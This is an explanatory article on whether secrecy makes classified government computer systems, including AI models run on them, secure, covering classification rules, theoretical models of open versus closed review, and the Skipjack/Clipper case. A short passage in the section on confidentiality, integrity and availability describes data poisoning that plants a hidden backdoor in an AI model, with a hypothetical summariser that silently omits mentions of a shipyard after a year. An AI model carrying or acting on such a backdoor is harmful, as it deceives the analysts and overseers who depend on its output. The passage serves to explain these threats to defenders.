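# Security through obscurity in classified government systems, and whether classified AI can be assumed secure

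## What classification protects, and what "security through obscurity" means

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers' ignorance of how a system works as a main protection. Engineers mostly use the phrase as a criticism. Governments keep many of their most important computers secret and separate from public networks, and people often infer that whatever runs on them is safe. Artificial intelligence has made that inference more consequential. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed US military and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced AI models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

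A classified system is a government computer system approved to hold information that the law restricts to people with a security clearance and a need to know. Each part of this definition refers to a protection with a different purpose.

### The protections around a classified system

The United States classifies information by how much harm a leak would do. Under the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), an official may mark information Confidential if its unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The order was still in force in August 2025, when the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees classification, submitted its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) under it. A Top Secret marking therefore records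 an official's judgement of how much harm a leak would do. It brings stricter handling rules, but it does not measure how hard it would be to break into the computer holding the document.

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's decision that they are eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular information. GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, describes the clearance process in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). An investigator looks into the applicant's background, an adjudicator decides whether they are eligible, and the government continues to vet them afterwards. A Top Secret clearance requires a deeper investigation than a Secret one. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency makes 85% of clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

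*Security Clearance Guide 2026*, Jones's guide for job seekers, relays an official count of about 3.7 million cleared people at the end of the 2023 fiscal year, some 1.26 million of them at Top Secret. Official figures on vetting deserve some caution. GAO checked 305 statistics that officials use to oversee the process, drawn from seven agencies, and found 191 of them inaccurate or incomplete. These errors make it hard to say how well the process runs, but they do not show that the wrong people hold clearances.

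The need-to-know rule is supposed to stop any of those millions of people from browsing at will, and compartments narrow access further. A compartment is a separately controlled body of information that even someone with a Top Secret clearance cannot see until an official grants them access. The 2009 White House order also lets senior officials create "special access programs" when a statute requires them, or when the threat to specific information is exceptional and the ordinary rules would not be enough. The number of people with access to such a program must stay "reasonably small".

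Directive 705 of the Intelligence Community, the group of US intelligence agencies, sets uniform physical and technical requirements for every sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a guarded room or building where staff handle compartmented intelligence. The construction rules are in a separate document, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2020). According to an overview by the Society of American Military Engineers (SAME, 2024), these rules cover accreditation as well as construction, so that one agency can accept a room that another has inspected.

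The computers in such rooms usually sit on separate networks. Current US rules do not require every classified system to have an air gap, which is the absence of any network connection to less trusted networks, although many people assume that they all have one. The rules are set out in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), which covers "national security systems", a slightly wider group that includes systems supporting military and intelligence missions as well as those that process classified information. The memorandum allows classification levels to be separated either between systems or on the same system, and it provides for commercial cloud companies to host some national security systems.

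Analysts on a secret network also need news reports, maps and software updates from outside, and some of their conclusions have to reach people with lower clearances. Cross-domain transfer is the controlled movement of data between networks of different classification, typically through equipment that inspects and filters what passes. Under the same memorandum, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, develops the requirements for this equipment and tests the products. A network with a live cross-domain link is not strictly air-gapped, and even a network without one takes in files by disc or drive.

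Before a system goes into use, a senior official signs an authorisation to operate, which means that the official has reviewed the evidence on the system's security and accepts the remaining risk. The White House rules of June 2026 make the published standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency, the minimum unless a government committee decides otherwise. They also require the NSA to run a centre that evaluates and certifies the security of these systems, but nobody in this process certifies that a system has no flaws.

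Systems with the same label have not always had the same protection, either. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Defends America's Warfighters and Intelligence Officers* (2026) says that one aim of the June 2026 rules is to give national security systems run by civilian agencies a defence comparable to that of military and intelligence systems, which suggests that they did not already have one. The rules also set up a working group to decide which civilian systems count as national security systems.

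Britain uses a different scheme, set out in the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy*. It is administrative, with no statute of its own, and has three tiers: OFFICIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. Each tier has a threat profile, which describes the attackers officials expect. Most government work is OFFICIAL, for which the policy provides "proportionate rather than guaranteed protection". SECRET and TOP SECRET information must travel on secure networks with dedicated physical infrastructure. Officials expect the most capable and determined attackers at TOP SECRET, where they assume that advanced hostile states will make breaking in a priority, spend heavily on it over long periods, and combine human agents with technical attacks.

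### Hiding a key and hiding a design

Arguments about obscurity often go wrong because people confuse four things that an owner might keep secret. The data are what the system exists to hold, such as a war plan or the questions an analyst types into a chatbot. The key is a short secret whose only purpose is to control access, such as a password or the number that unlocks an encrypted file. The design is how the system works, including its software, its layout, and the filters around an AI model. The fourth is the existence of flaws, which the owner may not know about.

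These secrets differ in what the owner can do after a leak. The owner can't make a war plan secret again, but can replace a key in minutes. Replacing a design can take years, and everyone who uses the old one has to switch. Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, are hard to place in any one of these categories. Their owner guards them like data, but anyone who copies them can usually run the model and study it for flaws for as long as they like, and replacing them means training the model again.

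A door lock shows the difference between relying on a secret key and relying on a secret design. A burglar who gets the manufacturer's drawings for a good lock learns exactly how it works but still cannot open it without the key. If the householder loses the key, a locksmith can change the cylinder so that the old key no longer works. Now suppose a lock opens for anyone who lifts the handle while turning it to the left, and the maker relies on nobody finding out. It may keep burglars out for years, but a burglar can buy the same lock and take it apart at home. Anyone who learns the trick can then open every door with that lock, and the householders may not hear that the secret is out.

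The owner of a key can also calculate how much protection it gives. A 128-bit key, a common size, has 2^128 possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. This assumes that the cipher has no shortcut, which is what cipher testers look for. Nobody can do a similar calculation for a secret design, because nobody can count how many guesses or bribes an attacker would need to get the drawings.

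In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born professor of German in Paris, published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The telegraph had multiplied the messages that armies had to protect, and equipment in the field was likely to fall into enemy hands. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later restated the principle as a design assumption: "The enemy knows the system being used." Some US government experts have made the same assumption. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin recalled a former official of an NSA computer security centre telling him that the standard assumption there was that the first unit of any new device went straight to the Kremlin.

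Secrecy about a system is not in itself security through obscurity. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, distinguish obscurity as the main protection from obscurity as one measure among many. They grant that hiding the workings of a well-protected system can make an attacker's job harder, since the attacker first has to find out how it works, but they object to relying on it. A classified network with an unpublished layout passes Kerckhoffs's test if its defences have been tested and would hold if the layout leaked, but fails if its managers skip the tests because the layout is secret. Outsiders can't tell from the classification label which kind of network it is.

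Flaws are the hardest of the four secrets to judge. A vulnerability is a flaw that could let an attacker break a system's security, and the 2009 White House order allows officials to classify vulnerabilities of systems relating to national security. Publishing a list of unrepaired flaws in a missile-warning network, for example, would plainly be dangerous. The order forbids officials to classify anything to hide inefficiency or administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials classified a flaw for security or for one of these forbidden reasons. Hall and colleagues describe the vulnerability as the flaw itself, not the particular attack that somebody found, so hiding it leaves it there for the next person who looks.

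### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists usually divide security into three properties, and the White House memorandum on AI uses them to define AI security. One of them, confidentiality, means that only authorised people can obtain the information. An AI system loses confidentiality when a spy copies the model weights. It can also lose some confidentiality without a break-in, through distillation, in which an attacker asks a model many questions and trains a copy on the answers.

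Integrity means that nobody has altered the system or its information without authority. Data poisoning violates integrity by planting material in the training data so that the model misbehaves. The misbehaviour may be a backdoor, which stays hidden until a chosen trigger sets it off. A poisoned model that summarises intelligence reports could work correctly for a year and then leave out every mention of a particular shipyard.

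Availability means that the system works when its users need it. An attacker who disables an AI service during a military operation does serious harm without stealing or changing anything. Suppliers can also threaten availability. The memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can switch off or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

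Classification levels depend on only one of these properties, confidentiality. Confidential, Secret and Top Secret all measure the damage that disclosure could cause. The 2009 White House order also requires classified computer systems to protect the integrity of their information, but a model's classification level doesn't indicate whether anyone tampered with it before it arrived or whether it will be running tomorrow.

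### Three things that people call classified AI

An AI model may run on a classified system, have been trained on classified data, or itself be classified. All three can be true of the same model, but each raises its own problems.

A model that merely runs on a classified system may be an ordinary commercial product. This is probably common, since the White House memorandum directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and treats building their own as the alternative when a commercial product will not do. Such a model is classified only because of where it runs. Other copies of its weights are in the company's data centres, or on the internet if the model is open, and anyone with a subscription or a download can probe a closely related model for flaws. The questions and answers on the government's copy are secret, but the model's design and weaknesses mostly are not.

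Secrets can get out of a model trained on classified data through its answers as well as through theft, because models sometimes repeat passages from their training material. Need-to-know rules also become harder to enforce, since documents that an agency once kept in separate compartments may now sit inside one model, which may answer anyone who can use it. Officials can already classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something that the items do not reveal individually, and a model trained on thousands of such items might have the same effect.

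A model is itself a secret when the government hides its existence, design or weights. This is the only case in which its owner could rely on obscurity in the strict sense, because it is the only one in which an attacker does not know how the model works.

### The claims inside the inference

"It is classified, therefore it is secure" sounds like one step. For an AI model it needs at least four claims to be true:

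1. Outsiders cannot get in.
2. Insiders will not let things out.
3. The contents were sound when they went in.
4. Someone would notice a failure.

Separate networks, guarded rooms and tested cross-domain equipment keep outsiders away. Clearances, need-to-know rules and compartments protect against insiders who misuse their authorised access or whom others exploit. Both sets of protections are elaborate, and governments have spent decades on them.

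Far fewer safeguards ensure that the contents of a classified system are sound. An air gap cannot undo the poisoning of a model before installation, and a vetted user cannot spot a backdoor just by looking. Testing before approval is the main safeguard, but the common methods for testing AI are new. In June 2026 the White House gave officials 120 days to submit standard ways of testing national security AI and draw up baseline security practices for it, which suggests that agencies had no agreed set of either.

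The conclusion also requires all four claims to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all four being true would be about 66%. Those numbers are invented, and the claims are surely not independent. An agency that guards its doors well probably vets its staff well too, which would raise the combined probability. Still, someone can be quite confident in each claim and have much less reason to be confident in the conclusion.

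Noticing a failure differs from the rest because a system can be secure with nobody watching it. But the common argument that a classified system must be safe because no one has heard of a breach works only if breaches are noticed and disclosed. In June 2026 the White House was still ordering new reporting standards so that officials across the government would learn of incidents affecting national security systems. The public hears less than those officials do, and cannot distinguish a network that nobody has broken into from one whose owners have not disclosed a breach or have not yet found it.

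## The theoretical case for and against relying on secrecy

Critics of obscurity argue that an owner who hides a system tends to overestimate how safe it is. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2003) wrote in *Internet Shield* that secrecy usually "contributes to a false feeling of security instead of to real security". Most security specialists agree, but they have published little to support the view. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) concedes that the consensus rests more on shared experience than on written records or peer review.

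Pieced together from several writers, the argument has five premises:

1. Any large system has flaws that its builders missed.
2. Few people can examine a secret system, so fewer of its flaws come to light.
3. Owners who expect nobody to look take less care over building and repair.
4. An owner who loses a secret design cannot replace it quickly, as they could a key.
5. Someone who has learned the secret and got in may leave no trace.

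If these premises are true, a secret system has more unrepaired flaws than its owner thinks, and the owner may learn of them long after an enemy does. Defenders of secrecy have a response to each premise.

### The premises and the replies to them

Few people dispute that flaws are inevitable. Their number also favours the attacker, as the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson showed in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. A system might have a million flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours, on average, to find. An attacker needs any one flaw, so about 1,000 hours of searching will do. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is roughly one in a thousand.

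Gene Spafford, a computer scientist who had helped to popularise the slogan "no security through obscurity", accepted that systems are full of flaws. But in *Security Through Obscurity*, a 2008 post for CERIAS, Purdue University's security research centre, he pointed out that a flaw does no harm while no attacker knows of it. He wrote that most systems already depend on this kind of obscurity, and that the public is often in little danger until somebody publishes the flaw with an exploit, a working method of using it. This is probably right about casual attackers, who mostly use what others have published. Spafford did not expect it to hold for long against "determined foes", the attackers British officials plan for at TOP SECRET.

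Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the classic case for open review in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), where they listed "open design" among their principles for secure computers. They argued that if protection depends only on keys, many reviewers can study the mechanism without putting it at risk. In *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* (2002), Bellovin and Bush added that open analysis in cryptography has repeatedly exposed weaknesses the designers had not thought of. They also described how security professionals kept quiet about a way of breaking into computers through the domain name system, the internet's address book. Attackers learned of it long before most defenders did, and the silence probably delayed the development of cryptographic protection. Their paper is a draft of a few pages that expired without becoming an internet standard,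 and it offers examples rather than measurements.

Defenders of secrecy usually reply that governments employ their own expert reviewers. The NSA's specialists could study the whole design of a secret cipher such as Skipjack, while outsiders could not. Publication also doesn't guarantee a review. In a comment on Spafford's post, his co-author Simson Garfinkel wrote that published code is safer only if people take the time to audit it and get the flaws fixed. Anderson similarly argued that volunteers mostly fix what irritates them, and that few will study the smartcard software in a free operating system as closely as an enemy government might.

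An agency with good reviewers may get more scrutiny of its systems in secret than it would in public. But Anderson found that evaluators paid by the vendor are often much worse at finding flaws than the people who attack a system after its release. Changing testers helps, because after one person has tested software until it seems very reliable, the next person often finds new bugs quickly. Even an expert, hardworking in-house team can miss attacks that a hostile outsider would try right away.

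The evidence that secrecy makes owners lax is mostly about companies. In his newsletter, Crypto-Gram (2003), Schneier discussed a century-old attack on master-key locks that the researcher Matt Blaze had rediscovered. Locks immune to the attack existed but were uncommon, because customers did not understand the risk and locksmiths preferred to keep selling the flawed ones. Schneier wrote that software companies had behaved the same way until researchers began to publish flaws routinely. Anderson's team had met vendors who fixed bugs only under pressure, such as after television coverage. The team once gave a vendor time to fix a flaw before publication, and the vendor spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

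Unlike a lock company, a defence ministry suffers directly when an enemy reads its secrets, and its commanders can order repairs without public pressure. But it has no customers who might leave. The law professor Peter Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, concluded that organisations without a market test, government agencies above all, have strong incentives to keep more secret about computer security than is good for society. Whether officials neglect repairs is a factual question that theory can't settle.

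Spafford used Schneier's word "brittle" for protection that depends on a secret design, because a design is so hard to replace once it leaks. One reply is that the military sometimes has no alternative. CITP Blog's *Security by Obscurity* points out that nobody can encrypt a troopship, so its safety depends on hiding its route. This is a fair defence of secret routes but a weaker one of secret computer designs. A route has to stay secret only for the length of a voyage, while a network's design may be in use for many years. The owner of a computer can also rely on keys instead.

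Computer secrets differ from physical ones mainly in that an intruder may leave no trace. Anyone would notice a stolen chair, but as Dave Aitel (2004) of the security company Immunity asked in reply to Swire on a security mailing list, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" Spafford thought that obscurity can help defenders detect intruders, because an attacker who does not know the layout has to probe for it, and the defenders may notice the probing. This benefit depends on monitoring the network well. An owner who hides the design but monitors the network badly may take the lack of detected intrusions as proof that the hiding worked.

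Defenders of secrecy also say that hiding a well-built system does no harm in itself and slows attackers down. Hall and colleagues accept this, but object that in the security community's long experience, hiding designs indirectly makes them worse through its effect on the reviewers and owners described in the second and third premises.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks on fully disclosed software flaws with attacks on those disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks happen sooner but did not change their total volume. Limited disclosure therefore delayed attacks, which helps an owner who uses the time for repairs. Schneier himself acknowledged in a 2002 issue of Crypto-Gram that publishing a vulnerability makes it more likely that someone will exploit it.

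The dispute is therefore largely about which effect is bigger, and three models try to work that out.

### Why open and closed systems can be equally secure

In 2002 Anderson proved that, under ideal conditions, opening a system makes no difference to its security in the long run, because it helps attackers and defenders equally in finding flaws. He used "closed" to mean only that flaws are harder to find and fix, whether for technical or legal reasons.

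The proof uses reliability growth theory, which engineers developed to predict how software improves with testing. Testers find the easy flaws first, so progress slows. After *t* hours of testing and repair, further searching turns up failures at a rate of about *K/t*, where *K* depends on the quality of the original code, so doubling the testing halves the rate.

Suppose that closing the design makes every flaw five times harder to find. The defenders then remove only as many flaws in *t* hours of testing as they would have removed from an open system in *t*/5 hours. Someone with full access to the resulting system would find failures at a rate of 5*K/t*. But the attackers lack that access, so they too work five times more slowly and find failures at a rate of *K/t*, the same as in the open system.

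Anderson's result depends on several assumptions. There must be enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws must be independent and similar in kind, people must find them at random, and the owner must fix each one as soon as it is found. He did not think real systems meet these conditions. He compared his result to a theorem in economics that all well-behaved auctions raise the same revenue on average. When European governments auctioned radio spectrum to phone companies, small differences in the rules led to huge differences in revenue, and the theorem was useful for identifying which conditions mattered.

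The most obvious departure in a classified system is that secrecy slows attackers but not the agency's reviewers, who can read the design. Anderson did not work out this case, but his formula gives a rough answer. He cites an estimate that flaws in mature systems are three to five times harder to find without the source code, the program as its programmers wrote it. If the factor is five and the agency's reviewers have spent 10,000 hours with full access, attackers find flaws at a rate of *K*/50,000 while the design stays secret. If the agency publishes the design, attackers lose their handicap, but outside reviewers add their own hours. The rate is then *K*/30,000 with 20,000 outside hours, which makes secrecy the better choice, and *K*/100,000 with 90,000, which makes publication better. The break-even point is 40,000 outside hours, four times what the agency spent itself.

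Volunteers are unlikely to spend 40,000 hours reviewing an obscure piece of military software, so on this calculation an agency with competent reviewers has good reason to keep it secret. They might well spend more than that on a widely used commercial AI model. But once a spy copies the secret design, attackers find flaws at a rate of *K*/10,000, which is five times the rate the agency expected and three times the rate if it had published the design and attracted 20,000 hours of outside review.

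Flaws are often related, so finding one can lead to others. Banks had used special processors to protect cash machine PINs for some 20 years without a known attack, mainly because few people outside the payment industry were interested in the obscure design. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

The assumption that owners repair flaws promptly is also doubtful. Anderson cites a study that found IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time somebody reported them. He also notes that the US government prefers to hear about flaws in some products before the public does, so that police and intelligence agencies can exploit them for a while. Delaying repairs reduces the benefit of both open and secret review.

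Secrecy can help defenders in some cases, such as when a researcher publishes a new type of attack. Anyone can search an open system's code to see whether the attack would work, but testing it on a closed system takes longer, which may give the owner time to act.

### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Swire, who had worked on computer security policy in the Clinton White House, started from two slogans that seem to contradict each other. Computer specialists say that there is no security through obscurity, while soldiers in the Second World War learned that loose lips sink ships. Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, argued that each is right in its own setting. Disclosing something about a system can help attackers, by pointing out a weakness they would have missed, and it can help defenders, by showing them what to repair. The balance depends on the size of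 each effect, which gives four cases:

| | Disclosure helps defenders a lot | Disclosure helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| **Disclosure helps attackers little** | Open source: publish | Public domain: little depends on it |
| **Disclosure helps attackers a lot** | Information sharing: tell those who need to act | Military and intelligence: keep secret |

How much attackers gain depends mostly on whether they can try again. Swire's 2001 draft gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. It may well catch the first trespasser, but anyone who survives it, or sees a companion fall in, will walk around it next time and tell others. A hidden defence becomes less effective as attackers return, learn from each attempt, and share what they have learned.

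Hidden traps work poorly in ordinary computer systems because attackers can keep trying. A hacker can probe a firewall (software that filters what enters a network) thousands of times from home, without the deaths involved in attacking a walled city. At the time of the draft, the US military was reporting more than 10,000 attacks a month on its computers. Secrecy protects standard software even less, because attackers can buy copies. Suppose there are 12 ways to tamper with a program, and the designer has booby-trapped 11 of them so that the program freezes permanently. An attacker with only one copy will probably fail, but one who can buy or make dozens can replace each frozen copy and keep trying until they find the way that works.

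Owners can make hidden defences last longer by changing them. If the householder fills in the old pits and digs new ones at random, a map of the old pits becomes useless. Swire suggested that software makers might ship many slightly different versions of a program for the same reason. Regularly changing keys and passwords has the same effect. Hidden surveillance hardly needs such changes, because an intruder who walks past a concealed camera learns nothing about it. Swire therefore thought the case for secrecy much stronger for monitoring than for firewalls or ciphers.

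Swire concluded that disclosure about military systems tends to help attackers but not defenders when defenders can reliably identify one another and a chain of command can put better defences in place. A classified network meets both conditions, so nobody needs to publish a flaw to reach the people who will fix it. But in the 2001 draft he warned that a wartime enemy will go to great lengths, and that the owner should assume such an enemy knows every flaw the owner knows about. Secrecy is therefore useful for gaining time, but it is a poor reason to leave a known flaw in place.

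An air-gapped military network gives a foreign intelligence service few easy attempts, so an attack on it is close to Swire's first-time attack. But military networks often run commercial software, which the service can buy and practice on until its attack works. Secrecy then protects only what is specific to the classified network, such as its layout, settings and monitoring.

The model uses only "high" and "low", not numbers. In *Swire on Disclosure*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, the security specialist Adam Shostack objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn from each attempt. Swire replied that this is often true. The difficulty is greatest for a classified system, whose managers may not know how many attempts there have been.

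### Who chooses to examine a secret system

Anderson and Swire say little about who decides to look for flaws. Park and Park modeled this in a paper published in October 2026. Sunoo Park also co-wrote the paper by Hall and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent, but the later one contains a mathematical proof that readers can check.

The simplest version has two hackers and two systems, one open and one closed. The systems are identical except that examining the open one is free and examining the closed one has a cost *k*. This cost covers missing documentation and legal risk, since some owners sue people who report flaws. Each hacker is malicious with some probability and otherwise acts in good faith, and does not know which kind the other is. A good-faith hacker who finds a flaw reports it so that the owner can fix it, while a malicious one exploits or sells it. Each hacker chooses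 to examine one system or neither.

Whoever first finds a usable flaw "wins" the system. If several hackers examine the same one, hacker *i* wins with probability

*p*ᵢ = *w*(*s*ᵢ) / [*w*(*s*₁) + … + *w*(*s*ₙ)],

where *s* is skill and *w* a weight that rises with it. Two equally skilled hackers each win half the time, and a hacker with three times the weight of a single rival wins three times out of four. Good-faith and malicious hackers have the same spread of skill. They differ in what a flaw is worth to them: *V*_B to a malicious hacker and a smaller amount, *V*_G, to one acting in good faith. Park and Park base this on the accounts of good-faith hackers, one of whom described an offer for a finding as "life-changing money".

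The result comes from adverse selection, the economists' term for a price or cost that drives away the people one would most like to attract. A hacker's only reason to pay for access to the closed system is that it is less crowded. Paying is worthwhile if the reward, multiplied by the improvement in the chance of winning, exceeds *k*. Because the malicious hacker's reward is larger, a smaller improvement is enough. At some skill levels, malicious hackers will therefore choose the closed system and good-faith hackers the open one. The reverse does not happen at any skill level.

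According to Lemma 1, if *V*_B is at least 2*k*, then in equilibrium (when neither hacker could do better by changing plans) the winner of a closed system is more likely to be malicious than the winner of an open one. The factor of two comes from the case in which both hackers choose the open system. The less skilled hacker wins there less than half the time, so a malicious hacker in that position would gain more than half of *V*_B by moving to the empty closed system. If that gain is at least *k*, some of these hackers will move.

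An example with invented numbers illustrates the condition. It has two equally skilled hackers, whereas Lemma 1 requires a spread of skills, but the payoffs are the same. Each hacker has a 10% chance of being malicious. A flaw is worth 10 to a malicious hacker and 2 to a good-faith one, and examining the closed system costs 3. No good-faith hacker will pay 3 to win 2. A malicious hacker who pays has a 95% chance of winning, because there is a 10% chance that the rival is also malicious, in which case each wins half the time. Paying is therefore worth 9.5 − 3 = 6.5, while staying with the open system is worth 5.5, so malicious hackers pay. The chance that at least one of the two hackers is malicious is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

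If the cost rises to 6, a malicious hacker would gain only 4 from examining the closed system alone, compared with 5 from sharing the open one. The reward is less than twice the cost, so nobody examines the closed system.

| Cost of examining the closed system | Who examines it | Chance that a malicious hacker wins the closed system | Chance that a malicious hacker wins the open system |
|---|---|---|---|
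| 3 | Malicious hackers only | 0.19 | 0 |
| 6 | Nobody | 0 | 0.10 |

The same model can therefore support either side, depending on how hard secrecy makes the system to examine. Moderate difficulty keeps out people who would have helped while still letting in people who do harm, but enough difficulty keeps everyone out and makes the closed system safer than the open one.

Theorem 1 covers the more realistic case of many hackers, whose number is uncertain and whose motivation varies. Malicious hackers tend to be more motivated, and the open and closed systems may differ in value. In every equilibrium, if someone has won the system, the winner is more likely to be acting in good faith when the system is open. This result does not account for the chance that nobody finds anything, which is higher for a closed system and could make it safer overall. Park and Park therefore prove two further results.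 If there are enough hackers on average, the open system is more likely to have a good-faith winner, even counting the cases where nobody wins. The closed system is also more likely to have a malicious winner, provided that very strong motivation is clearly more common among malicious hackers. A second theorem extends the results to many systems.

Park and Park calculated cautious upper bounds on the number of hackers needed under 54 combinations of assumptions, with one hacker in five malicious. In 48 of them, the bound was below 100. It rose to 4,303 when good-faith and malicious hackers had nearly the same motives, the closed system was expensive to examine and skill mattered a great deal.

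Park and Park also note that their result assumes examining an open system takes no effort. If everyone must spend even a little effort, then as the number of hackers grows, crowding leaves only the most motivated willing to examine any system. The mix of malicious and good-faith hackers then becomes similar in open and closed systems, so the result may fail for very large numbers of hackers. Park and Park expect it to hold for realistic numbers, and it holds if even a small fraction of good-faith hackers need no effort, for example because they find flaws by accident. Still, this is a strong assumption, because reading a large program takes weeks of expert time even when the code is free.

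### Applying the model to classified systems

The argument below extends Park and Park's reasoning to classified systems, which they do not model. Three features of these systems change the calculation.

Good-faith outside researchers can't examine a classified system without committing a crime. In the example, a cost of 3 had already kept them away, so the ban changes nothing. The ban matters more for a system that is closed but easy to examine, where some good-faith researchers would otherwise have helped.

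A foreign service that wants a particular country's war plans also has no substitute target, so it will attack whenever the expected reward exceeds the cost. In the example, a cost of 6 protected the closed system only because a malicious hacker could earn nearly as much elsewhere. At that cost, the foreign service still expects a net gain of 9.5 − 6 = 3.5, so the chance that a malicious hacker wins the classified system rises from 0 back to 0.19. To deter such attackers, the agency would have to raise the cost to the full value of the prize rather than half of it.

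The agency can replace the missing outsiders with a red team, a group authorised to attack the system to test it. Because the testers earn a salary, the cost of access doesn't drive them away. If that cost is again 3 and the spies have no other target, one tester as skilled as the attackers cuts the chance of a malicious win from 0.19 to about 0.10. A tester with a quarter of an attacker's weight in the contest cuts it only to about 0.15, so Anderson's doubts about paid evaluators matter here. Three testers as good as the attackers would deter them altogether, because even a lone attacker would expect to win only 2.5, less than the cost of 3.

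These figures understate the agency's risk in two ways. First, three testers deter nobody if the prize is worth 100, and officials who protect Top Secret systems consider a capable enemy more likely than one in ten. If one equally skilled attacker is certain to try, that attacker has a 25% chance of finding a flaw before three testers do, and the agency needs nine testers to reduce the chance to 10%. Second, the simple contest ends when somebody finds a flaw. In a system like Anderson's, with a million flaws, a red team can find many of them first and still miss the one that the enemy uses.

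The theorem fits classified systems less well than the example does. It requires a large pool of hackers, and perhaps only a handful of foreign services could seriously attack an isolated military network. If none of them happened to target a particular network, it would stay safe even if it were poorly built. Owners can't count on that for the most important networks, because foreign services are most likely to target those.

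Park and Park note that AI tools let more people find flaws, and find them much faster, while human developers struggle to check and repair what the tools find. They expect this to strengthen their result, because more people will search and good-faith hackers will have less reason to report flaws that nobody fixes. However, an agency could use the same tools internally and get far more review without giving any outsiders security clearance. That would weaken the objection that too few people examine a secret system, but only if the agency can repair flaws as fast as its tools find them.

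A commercial AI model on a classified system is a special case because both good-faith researchers and attackers can easily examine its public version. The agency benefits from the researchers' discoveries only if it installs the corrected version, which on an isolated network means approving it and physically carrying it in. Until then, anyone who reads about the correction knows of a flaw that the classified copy probably still has.

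## What outsiders found when secret ciphers became known

A few secret ciphers have become public, which allows a rough before-and-after test of closed review. Outsiders can then find flaws that the owner's reviewers missed, or knew about and kept quiet. A cipher is about the easiest thing to review in secret because it is small and exactly specified, so an agency that does well with a cipher may still do badly with a whole network or a large AI model.

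Outsiders can judge only the ciphers that became known. These cases could make closed review look worse than it is, if governments keep their best ciphers secret for longest, or better than it is, if foreign services have quietly broken some of the secret ciphers still in use. The cases can therefore show how closed review succeeds or fails, but not how often. They also don't isolate the effect of secrecy, because designers deliberately weakened some of the ciphers.

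### Skipjack and the Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a new encryption system for sensitive but unclassified communications. The system was built around Clipper, a tamper-resistant chip that ran Skipjack, a secret cipher from the NSA. Officials wanted to give users strong encryption while still allowing police with legal authority to listen in.

Each conversation had its own 80-bit session key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it received a law-enforcement access field (LEAF), which contained an encrypted copy of the session key. Only a second key, unique to the sender's chip, could decrypt that copy, and two government agencies each held half of this second key. Police who intercepted a conversation could ask both agencies for their halves, rebuild the chip's key and recover the session key.

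Because the government had classified Skipjack as Secret, NIST invited outside experts to examine the cipher and publish their findings. Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) reported theirs in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*. The five reviewers met twice, for three days each, and worked separately in the weeks between. They ran statistical tests on an NSA supercomputer and checked the cipher against known methods of attack. But they acknowledged that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years of work, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had done its own. Dozens of NSA evaluators had tried to break Skipjack, many of them for at least a year.

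The reviewers found no significant risk that a shortcut could break Skipjack. To assess the risk of an attacker trying every key, they compared Skipjack with DES, the standard civilian cipher of the time. Skipjack's key was 24 bits longer. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 × 1.5 = 36 years, until 2029, for breaking Skipjack to become as cheap as breaking DES was in 1993.

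They also concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires. The government had kept the design secret because anyone who knew it could build compatible devices without the police access, and because foreign analysts could learn the NSA's design techniques from it.

NSA staff had briefed the reviewers on the LEAF, but the reviewers put off judging it until a later report on the whole system. Less than a year later, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around it. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) describes his experiments on prototype cards that the NSA had supplied. He used only the cards' normal interface and never opened the hardware or learned the cipher.

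The 128-bit LEAF contained the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit encrypted session key, and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip did not have the sender's serial number or unique key, so it could test only the checksum. A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random 128-bit string in 65,536 would pass. A sender could therefore try random strings on their own card until one passed, then send that instead of the real LEAF. The recipient's chip would accept it and decrypt the message as usual, but police would find random bits where the session key should have been. At 38 milliseconds per attempt, the search took about 42 minutes on average.

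Blaze thought forging a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF) took too long for telephone calls but was practical for email and stored files. Using 60 cards in parallel would cut the time to under 45 seconds. Two people who cooperated could avoid police access more easily, because the recipient's chip could generate a LEAF and feed it back to itself, so the sender never had to transmit one.

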